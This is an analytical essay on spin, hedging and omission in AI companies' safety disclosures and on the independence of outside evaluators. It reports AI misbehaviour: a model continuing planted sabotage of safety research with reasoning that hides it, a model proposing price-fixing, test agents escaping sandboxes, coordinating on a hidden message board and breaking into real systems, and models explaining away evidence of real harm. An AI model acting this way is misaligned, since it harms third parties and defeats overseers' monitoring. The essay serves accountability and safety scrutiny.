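Outside reviewers can dispute a graded word such as "low" even when it has no number attached. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of "very low" catastrophic risk from AI that automates research and development. METR agreed with the August report that the risk from the models of mid-July had been "low", but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The disagreement about the threshold is more informative than the agreement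 about "low", because two people can both say "low" and mean risks that differ tenfold.

### Good news first

A document can mislead through emphasis even if every sentence in it is accurate. Medical researchers who study this call it *spin*. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron et al., 2010) defines spin as reporting that highlights a treatment's benefits although the trial's main result was not statistically significant, or that distracts readers from that result. The definition applies whatever the writers' motive. Boutron and colleagues examined 72 trials with nonsignificant main results and found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts.

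*Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* reviewed 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer, and found spin in 25. In 20 of these, the writers used optimistic language, such as calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging" or a "trend toward improvement". In 12, they drew attention to a secondary result that looked better.

Spin also spreads from one document to the next. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* compared 70 press releases with the articles they described, and found spin in 40% of the abstracts' conclusions and 47% of the releases. A release was much more likely to have spin if the abstract did. Reading the whole article is not a complete remedy, because the main text can contain spin too. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*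 examined 93 reports and found spin in 57% of abstracts and 67% of main texts.

Spin influences experts, though perhaps only modestly. In a 2014 experiment, Boutron and colleagues randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read cancer trial abstracts either with spin or rewritten without it. On a scale from 0 to 10, the clinicians rated the treatment's benefit at 3.6 on average with spin and 2.9 without.

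Spin is harder to identify in a system card than in a clinical trial report. Researchers normally choose a trial's main outcome in advance, so a reviewer can check whether the conclusion matches it. An AI company runs hundreds of tests and decides afterwards which ones to put in the summary.

In the launch post for Claude Fable 5 and its twin, Mythos 5, Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour in its automated assessment as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". In the executive summary of the models' system card, Anthropic called Mythos 5 "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview, and said that it sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

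Several results in the detailed sections are worse than "comparable" suggests. In tests based on real coding sessions that had gone wrong, Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8. Anthropic called this "an apparent regression", though it flagged only 1% to 2% of sessions. In a simulation run by the testing firm Andon Labs, models ran competing vending-machine businesses. When Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only one to propose price-fixing, which it called "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before going ahead.

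The UK AI Security Institute found the largest change. When it gave Mythos 5 safety research to do, the model never undermined the work on its own initiative. The institute also gave the model records in which an AI agent had already begun to sabotage the research, and let it continue from there. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. In 69% of the cases where it continued and the record included reasoning, its reasoning didn't match its visible output, which the institute treats as covert behaviour.

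In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, wrote that the card reports such regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence shows. They found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and regard the problem as industry-wide. They also credit Anthropic with giving more information than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with others.

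The criticism is fair for the sabotage result, which the executive summary leaves out. It is less fair for self-harm, another of Simula's examples, because the summary mentions "some regressions" in how the model responds to users who discuss suicide. Simula also says that Mythos 5 and its safeguards have become worse at blocking prompt injections, but the summary reports the best result so far on Gray Swan's external test.

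Simula's own summary also omits an important condition when it describes Mythos 5 as "about seven times more likely to compromise safety research tasks" than older versions. That figure is the ratio of 14% to 2%, and it applies only when somebody has started the sabotage for the model. Without that condition, readers will think that Mythos 5 sabotages research unprompted, which the institute never observed. The summary also omits an improvement the institute found. Mythos 5 partially refused to help with safety research in 7.2% of cases, about half the rate of the earlier models.

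OpenAI gave one piece of bad news more prominence in its overview for Astra. The fifth of its seven headline points is that Astra's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". The heavily hedged sentence about hidden reasoning appears in the explanation below it, but even someone who skims the headings will see the decline.

A reader can check a long card for spin by searching it for words such as "regression", "worse", "higher than" and "however", and seeing which of the results found this way also appear in the summary.

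### The net impression

Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a point that matters to their decision. The FTC judges the *net impression* of the whole advertisement, so an advertisement can be deceptive even if every sentence in it is literally true. Accurate details in the text may not correct a false headline, because a reasonable person may read only the headline.

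A federal appeals court applied this rule in 2006, in a case about small checks, usually for $3.50, that companies had mailed to businesses and individuals. According to small print on the back, anyone who cashed the check was signing up for paid internet access. Fewer than 1% of the 225,000 customers billed ever used the service. The court held that the mailing was deceptive despite the truthful small print.

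By this standard, a hedge protects a company only if it changes how a reasonable reader understands the claim. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the example of a sales presentation telling business customers that AI agents run in contained environments. Words like "sandboxed" and "isolated" may be harmless description in one document but a testable product claim in another. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so a successful test afterwards does not meet this requirement.

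Saying "we believe" also gives a company limited protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the speaker omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. If a company says it believes its safeguards are sufficient, readers will assume that somebody tested them.

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Brinsa, the FTC had not said when it announced the investigation whether it was building a case about deception, unfair practices, or both. An investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law. It is unclear how the net impression rule would apply to a system card of several hundred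 pages, which few consumers read. Launch posts and sales material are more obvious targets.

When a company writes "We have not seen evidence of X," readers learn little about X, but the company has made a factual claim about what it knew at the time. Subpoenas could make that claim easier to check. If internal records showed that staff had already seen such evidence, the claim would be false.

### Informative and empty hedges

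Hedges are often accurate. No company can show that its model has no universal jailbreak, but it can report that testers found none in about 1,000 hours. Without the hedge, the claim would be stronger than the evidence. Dropping hedges also misleads readers, as in Simula's summary and Transformer's version of what OpenAI said about catching sandbagging. If critics treat every admission of doubt as an evasion, companies will have a reason to stop making them.

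Ideally, a company's stated confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that the claims it calls 90% likely turn out true about 90% of the time. Outsiders can check this only if the company makes many claims that are specific enough to be proved wrong. Suppose it publishes 20 independent predictions, each at 90%, and six turn out wrong. A calibrated forecaster would get six or more wrong only about 1% of the time, so readers would have good reason to discount the company's next prediction. Readers can't score a single statement that the risk of catastrophe is "very low" this way, but they could judge the company's record on smaller predictions about jailbreaks or error rates.

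Whether a hedge is informative depends on what the whole sentence, including the hedge, rules out. A company's statement that it "may consider pausing" rules out nothing, because it would be true whether or not the company paused. Anthropic forecast that Fable 5's safeguards would hold for several days against top experts. The forecast is hedged, since it admits that the safeguards can fail, but a team that reliably broke them in an afternoon would prove it wrong.

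The UK AI Security Institute warned that models that continue sabotage in its test may not do so in real use, because they may never encounter a task that somebody has already begun to sabotage. It added that a model could end up in a similar position if it misunderstood a user's intentions at first, or if small misbehaviour escalated. Someone who runs AI agents can use this hedge to work out which situations to watch for.

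OpenAI could make its sentence about hidden reasoning informative in the same way. To use invented numbers as an example, it might say that its methods detected hidden reasoning in eight of ten models trained to conceal it, but detected none in Astra. It might add that it therefore expects Astra to evade monitoring only on tasks that take a skilled person less than ten minutes. The real numbers might be less favorable, but an outside tester would know what result would prove OpenAI wrong.

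## What is left out, and who can check

Omissions are harder for a reader to weigh than hedges, which are on the page. OpenAI, for example, never published how many times it ran its planted-target test on GPT-6 Astra, or what score would count as High in AI self-improvement. Economists have a well-known argument about what to infer from such omissions.

### Why silence should look bad

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), studied sellers who know more about a product than buyers do. Applied to a safety test, their argument has four premises:

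1. The company knows its result.
2. It can prove the result to readers at almost no cost.
3. Readers know that the company has a result.
4. Readers assume the worst of a company that stays silent.

If all four hold, every company except one with the worst possible result does better by publishing.

The fourth premise sounds cynical, but readers can arrive at it by ordinary reasoning. Suppose companies' failure rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and readers start by assuming that a silent company is average, at 50%. Every company with a lower rate gains by publishing. The companies still silent then have rates between 50% and 100%, with an average of 75%. Once readers notice this, companies between 50% and 75% gain by publishing too, and the average among the silent rises to 87.5%. After *n* such revisions it is

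100% − 100% / 2ⁿ⁺¹

which gets ever closer to 100%.

In practice the premises often fail. Publishing may take staff time, help competitors or give attackers ideas. Suppose publishing hurts a company as much as if readers thought its failure rate were ten points higher. A company with failure rate *t* is then indifferent between publishing and staying silent when *t* + 10 equals the average rate of the silent companies, (*t* + 100) / 2. That gives *t* = 80, so companies with failure rates above 80% stay silent.

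The third premise fails if some companies never ran the test and can't prove that they didn't. Companies with bad results can then stay silent and be mistaken for them. If a share *q* of companies has no result, the average rate among silent companies is 1 / (1 + √*q*). The table also includes a case in which half of a company's readers take silence to mean an average result.

| Situation | Tested companies that stay silent | Average failure rate of all silent companies |
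|---|---|---|
| All four premises hold | Only those at 100% | 100% |
| Publishing costs as much as ten points | Above 80% | 90% |
| One company in ten never ran the test | Above 76% | 76% |
| Half of readers assume silence means average | Above 67% | 83% |

An omission is still a bad sign in every row, but it is weaker evidence than the simple argument suggests, and how much weaker depends on what was left out. OpenAI knows how many times it ran the planted-target test, and publishing the number would take almost no effort and help no attacker. A reader can therefore reasonably assume the least favourable number consistent with the published percentages, about 75 runs. But a company that publishes no biology score for a variant such as Astra Pro may not have run the test. Companies also have a reason not to run a test if they would have to publish a bad result.

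### Readers are too trusting

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the argument in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Volunteers played 45 rounds of a two-player game. In each round, the sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could show the number to the receiver or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

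In theory, senders should reveal every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should guess 1 when the sender says nothing. In practice, senders revealed high numbers but often withheld low ones, and receivers guessed too high, on average, when the sender said nothing. Senders predicted these guesses accurately, on average, and withheld low numbers because they correctly expected to profit from it. Receivers came closer to the theory when they got repeated feedback about the withheld numbers. Readers of system cards seldom get that feedback, because withheld results rarely become public.

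These were volunteers playing for small sums, and a regulator may be warier. But shoppers have made the same mistake. Alan Mathios found in 2000 that before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, every low-fat salad dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings did not. Shoppers could have inferred that a dressing without a label was probably high in fat. Many apparently had not, because the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of the market once the law required labels.

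Even if companies were forced to publish their results, readers could still miss or misread them. In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to report truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders chose a complicated report more than half the time and profited from receivers' systematic mistakes in reading it. Many readers will miss a result on page 250 of a system card, even though it is public.

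### What companies leave out

To notice an omission, a reader needs a list of what a full report would contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides one for tests of chemical and biological ability, informed by consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The list includes, for example, how many questions a test has, who graded the answers, which safeguards were on, how people score on the same test and what result would show that the company's conclusion is wrong. If a detail would be dangerous to publish, the company can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement instead.

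In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, three of the people behind STREAM, used it to compare spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them separately scored each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three then settled disagreements in meetings, and they invited the companies to object before they finished.

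Together, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, but any single test met far fewer. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test and 8 of 22 for another. The best-documented test in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and the best-documented test in Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. No report met the other seven. None included a sample question, a full account of how the testers got the best performance from the model, or a description of what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

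The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so they weren't ignoring a standard. The scores also measure how well a company described its tests, and a badly described test may still be a good one. But two of the omissions clearly affected what readers would conclude. When Reed and colleagues added the human experts' scores that Google DeepMind had left out, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of its six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. For one of these tests, the experts had answered a harder version, so that comparison favors the model.

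OpenAI's omission made o3 look like less of an advance over its predecessor, o1, than it was. Both models scored 59% on a virology test when OpenAI asked them to pick the one right answer. The test's developer, SecureBio, recommends a harder format that asks for every right answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But OpenAI could have warned that the easier format might hide a difference.

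The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores AI developers out of 100 for what they disclose about training data, computing power, risks, use and other matters, so it covers much more than safety tests. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the drop doesn't show that the same companies disclosed 18 points less. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a high test score reflects skill or memorized answers.

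A larger survey, *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), suggests that reporting is still poor. It collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. The database depends on what contributors and software extracted, so some of the missing settings may be in the original documents. The differences between organisations' results are harder to dismiss, and they are a good reason to distrust a score that only the model's developer has measured.

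### What outside testers leave out

Outside testers can check a company's results, but their reports have gaps too. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside bodies such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. It scored each report on nine items, from 0 for no account to 2 for a thorough one. The average score was 0.86.

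The reports scored highest on their limitations (1.30) and on what the testers had examined (1.25). They scored only 0.35 on access and resources, which covers how much of the system the testers could see and how much time, money and computing power they had. The average for integrity, which covers how the testers were chosen and paid, was 0.15. All seven reports by outside bodies scored zero on integrity, and only three of the seven included any information about access.

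A zero here means that a reader of the report alone could not have told an independent investigation from one that the company had narrowed and paid for. It doesn't mean that the tester had a conflict of interest, and some of these bodies describe their funding elsewhere. Practice has since improved. METR now states at the start of its reviews what the company could remove, and OpenAI's Astra card gives the length of Apollo's short test window.

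### Degrees of independence

The word "independent" can describe very different arrangements. The table sets out four common ones.

| Who tests | What this adds | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Full access and detailed knowledge of the model | Its choice of tests and of which results to publish |
| An outside firm that the company pays | Other people's skills and methods | That the firm doesn't soften its findings to keep the client |
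| An outside body with little time or access | A view from people who don't need the product to succeed | That a serious fault would have shown up in the time |
| An outside body with deep access and freedom to publish | Conclusions that the company can't suppress | The body's judgment, especially on evidence it can't show |

Letting a company choose and pay its own tester can badly distort the results. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.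 AI testing differs in many ways, and testers can win business by finding flaws, but the experiment is good evidence that how a tester is chosen and paid can change the result.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine one system. At the second, auditors see more private information and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The top two levels aren't technically feasible yet. Several of the writers work for organisations that carry out such audits and would benefit from more demand for them, but the proposal would also restrict those organisations. It would make disclosure of financial ties compulsory and impose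 waiting periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies.

### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic came closer to the last row of the table than AI companies usually have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff got desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), on the French technology site Clubic, reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions.

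Anthropic can remove any non-public information from what METR publishes. METR can disclose that Anthropic has done so, and can say whether its findings depend significantly on the missing material.

The first big test of these terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which asked how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that over eleven weeks, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. METR was free to publish this conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found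 most informative.

The evidence that remains public is inconclusive. On an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would be useful, but outsiders can't give one without seeing that evidence. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

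Access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of a claim. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version expressed more doubt. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from figures in the private version. The public sentence may well have been true. But including the hedge would have told competitors little more, since they already knew roughly where Anthropic stood, and would have changed what many readers concluded.

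METR has worked under other terms as well, and the differences show why readers should look for them.

| Work by METR | Terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, October 2026 | METR saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication | No redactions, and minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Employee-like access and no veto, but Anthropic could redact | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
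| Pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | One-month assessment of risks from the companies' internal AI agents | No important redactions beyond those METR noted |

The first row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes call "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had more formal power over that review than over the November assessment, but removed nothing. The right to publish is therefore less useful than it sounds if the company can withhold the evidence, and a veto does less harm if the company doesn't use it. Readers can't see the reviews a company vetoed, though, so the right to publish is still worth having.

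METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot, which suggests that OpenAI, Google and Meta can also let outsiders examine sensitive risks without hiding what the conclusions depend on. The pilot examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers. Examining that probably reveals fewer trade secrets than examining the speed of research.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment and is funded by donations, according to its website. It did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. It depends more on access, since a company can decline to invite a harsh critic back. It is reassuring, then, that METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report. One of the faults it found was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a small staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with Anthropic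 that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. Anthropic gave METR more access after the criticism.

Access alone isn't enough. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that the testers' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reported. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell a good evaluator from a friendly one. She thinks METR came fairly close to this in its investigation of an incident at OpenAI, although it did not publish its prompts or code. The November assessment fell well short of this standard.

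### Reasons for withholding

Companies say they keep evidence private mainly because some of it could help people misuse a model and some could help competitors. Anthropic gives both reasons, and lists computing power and training methods as examples of commercially sensitive information.

The first reason is strong for a narrow range of material, such as detailed questions about making a weapon. It doesn't justify leaving out the number of questions, the judge's error rate or the experts' average score. Nor does it require keeping the questions completely secret. Reed and colleagues point out that a company can print one example with the dangerous parts removed.

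The commercial reason is more awkward, as Anthropic's dispute with a committee of the British Parliament shows. In November, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full METR assessment. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on December 4. She wrote that the redacted information was highly sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

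If Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down, as it says it does, then not speeding up rivals is a safety reason as well as a commercial one. But a company that cared only about its lead would give the same reason. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the refusal added to concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. That request seems fair, because a committee that keeps the material private would not give it to rival developers and could check whether the redactions were justified, though every extra reader raises the risk of a leak.

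### Matching the claim to the evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a three-tier rule for cases in which full publication is impossible. Under it, the less a company lets others check, the less it may claim.

| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with enough detail to repeat the test | An ordinary scientific claim |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, while the public gets a summary and reasons for the redactions | A strong but qualified claim |
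| Restricted | Nobody outside the company | Background only, and not a claim that a model is below a threshold or safe to release |

They illustrate this with an invented model. A claim that its refusal rate rose from 71% to 94% on a public set of prompts belongs in the first tier. A claim that it stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private weapons questions belongs in the second. The company's statement that 90 days of monitoring showed no escalating incidents belongs in the third, so it can't justify the release.

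The proposal covers papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but companies can publish system cards without a conference's approval. Its confidential panel would handle at most five papers a year at first. Qualified reviewers are scarce and often have ties to the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude anyone who had worked with the company in the past five years, which shrinks the pool further. They respond to the worry that the proposal would drive companies away by arguing that readers learn something about a claim when a company won't show its evidence even in confidence.

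Readers can apply the rule now, before any conference adopts it. METR's estimate for Anthropic fits the second tier, since qualified outsiders saw the evidence and explained what was missing. OpenAI's statement that Astra is below its High threshold for self-improvement ranks lower, because OpenAI's account of the test leaves out the threshold, which would hardly help a competitor or an attacker. Until someone outside the company confirms the comparison, readers have to take OpenAI's word for it.

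### The most open company gets the most criticism

Outside reviewers can only criticize the results they can see. Suppose two companies each run 100 tests, and each company's model gets worse on ten of them. One company publishes everything, and the other publishes only 20 good results. A reviewer will find ten regressions at the first company and none at the second, although the models are equally safe.

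In practice, companies that disclose more seem to draw more scrutiny. Stein-Perlman's review covered three companies that had published reports. Reed and colleagues chose the same three partly because some others had published nothing for their leading models, or too little to compare. Simula's researchers criticised Anthropic for playing down regressions that they had found in Anthropic's own card. Anthropic's redactions made news, but it had something to redact only because it had given METR access.

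In Grossman and Milgrom's argument, companies publish because readers punish silence. If readers instead punish published faults and overlook silence, a company does best by saying little. The transparency index raises the possibility of a milder form of this. The large American developers score in the middle, and the index suggests that they want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one.

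Companies can also use this worry as an excuse. Reporting a regression doesn't make it harmless, and Anthropic was right to reverse its hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 even though critics had learned of it from Anthropic. Readers can correct the comparison between companies by listing the same items for each one, such as the judge's error rate, the number of runs, the human baseline and who checked the result, and leaving a visible blank wherever a company gives no answer. If the answer would have been easy and harmless to publish, the blank should count against the company at least as much as a mediocre number would.

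## What later events showed about earlier claims

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can turn software flaws into attacks, and were looking for its answers. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the break-in on July 21 and wrote that its benchmarks "run in a highly isolated environment", in which models could reach only an internal service for installing software packages.

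That phrase describes what OpenAI had intended, but the models escaped through the package service, using a previously unknown flaw. A day earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had described a separate escape, in which a pre-release model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI says it had tested the ExploitGym sandbox. To find out how isolated it was, a reader would have had to ask about the attack budget, in particular whether anyone had tasked a model this capable with escaping. OpenAI is now building tools that use its own models for such tests.

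OpenAI also wrote in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of an alert on July 19, but Hugging Face had made the attack public three days earlier. On August 26, OpenAI disclosed earlier signs in the blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work alone left notes for one another. The team had also seen agents reaching the internet without permission.

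On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to agents that were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop, a decision that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with. In early July the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the crash didn't know about the message board, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

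OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ on how serious this was. The blog post says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says they "could have".

OpenAI said the July announcement was preliminary, and it published the promised technical report about five weeks later. But someone who read only the announcement would have thought the company caught the problem as soon as it appeared. When a company says it detected an incident itself, readers should ask for the dates of both the first alert and the alert that led to action.

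### Whether the usual safeguards would have stopped it

OpenAI had switched off many of its safeguards for the ExploitGym tests to measure what the models could do without them. It has since argued that its products would not have behaved this way, and that argument became stronger within a week.

| Document | What OpenAI wrote | Evidence it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report, August 26 | Production safeguards "would have detected" the incident as unsafe | Tests of several safeguards, some of them "preliminary experiments" |
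| Blog post, August 26 | Its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in | Retrospective tests of the monitors |
| *Path to Astra*, September 1 | It believes its production safeguards at the time "would have prevented" the incident | "Retrospective testing" |

Detecting an attack does not necessarily prevent it. OpenAI's own tool detected suspicious activity on June 27, but the staff let the test continue. Some production safeguards block an action automatically, so "prevent" may still be the right word, but only for those safeguards.

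The blog post describes the monitoring system OpenAI was using in August, whereas the claim in *Path to Astra* is about safeguards "at the time". OpenAI had also improved its monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident, "using the hindsight of our investigation". This was sensible, but it makes the monitor's success on the same incident much less impressive. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitor's designers had not seen.

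In another experiment, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of its products. That is a large effect, but there were a great many agents. Greenblatt, who worked on an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, puts the number that used the message board at about 1,200 (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In OpenAI's later planted-target test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in 56% of runs without production safeguards. If the agents had started from a similar rate, a hundredfold reduction would have left 0.56%. The chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents would still have tried is

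1 − (1 − 0.0056)¹²⁰⁰ = 99.9%

An attempted break-in may fail, but these agents shared what they learned, so a single success could have helped hundreds of others. OpenAI's claim of prevention therefore depends mostly on the layers that block individual dangerous actions. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it checked. An attack with many steps usually fails if most of them are blocked, so OpenAI may well be right.

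The outside investigators, METR and Redwood, can't settle this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well the safeguards worked. It covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly from July 7 to 13. Greenblatt notes that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. They took no payment and had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, so their work is strong evidence on the questions it did cover. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says their analysis is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37. A reader who saw both on the same day could easily assume that the investigators had checked OpenAI's report.

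OpenAI's claim is relevant to customers who wonder whether ChatGPT might attack a third party. But the incident also raised the question of whether OpenAI can contain its models during testing, and the claim offers no reassurance about that, since the safeguards were off and would have been off again in the next test of the same kind. OpenAI has since required monitoring of the models' reasoning in such tests, which is better evidence about containment than the retrospective claim.

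### What Claude believed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The tests came from Irregular, the outside lab that also tested GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

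Anthropic said Claude had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. It withdrew much of that explanation in a longer assessment published after August.

| What Anthropic wrote on July 30 | What it found later |
|---|---|
| The incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment | The models showed two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Claude believed the systems it attacked were simulated | Two of the three models explained away considerable evidence that they were real, and the third knew its target was real |
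| The newest model stopped when it realised its target was real | When Anthropic re-ran it from points in the transcript, it usually went on attacking |
| The safeguards on released models would have blocked the behaviour | Claude Fable 5's filters would have blocked all three incidents, and those in one coding product two of the three |

The July account relied on what the models had written in their reasoning. Anthropic later said it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". To test whether a belief drives an action, one can change the belief and see whether the action changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly carried on,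 stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Readers could have had doubts in July, because Anthropic had included the inconvenient facts. It reported that Mythos 5 had noted early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then reasoned away the concern. It also wrote that a human participant going to the same lengths would probably have realized this was no longer just an exercise. Readers could also have seen that Anthropic's evidence for what Claude believed was mainly Claude's own statements.

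The point about the newest model had an even weaker basis because it came from one run. Anthropic warned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison, but a few paragraphs later it listed the model's decision to stop as one of its reasons for "cautious optimism".

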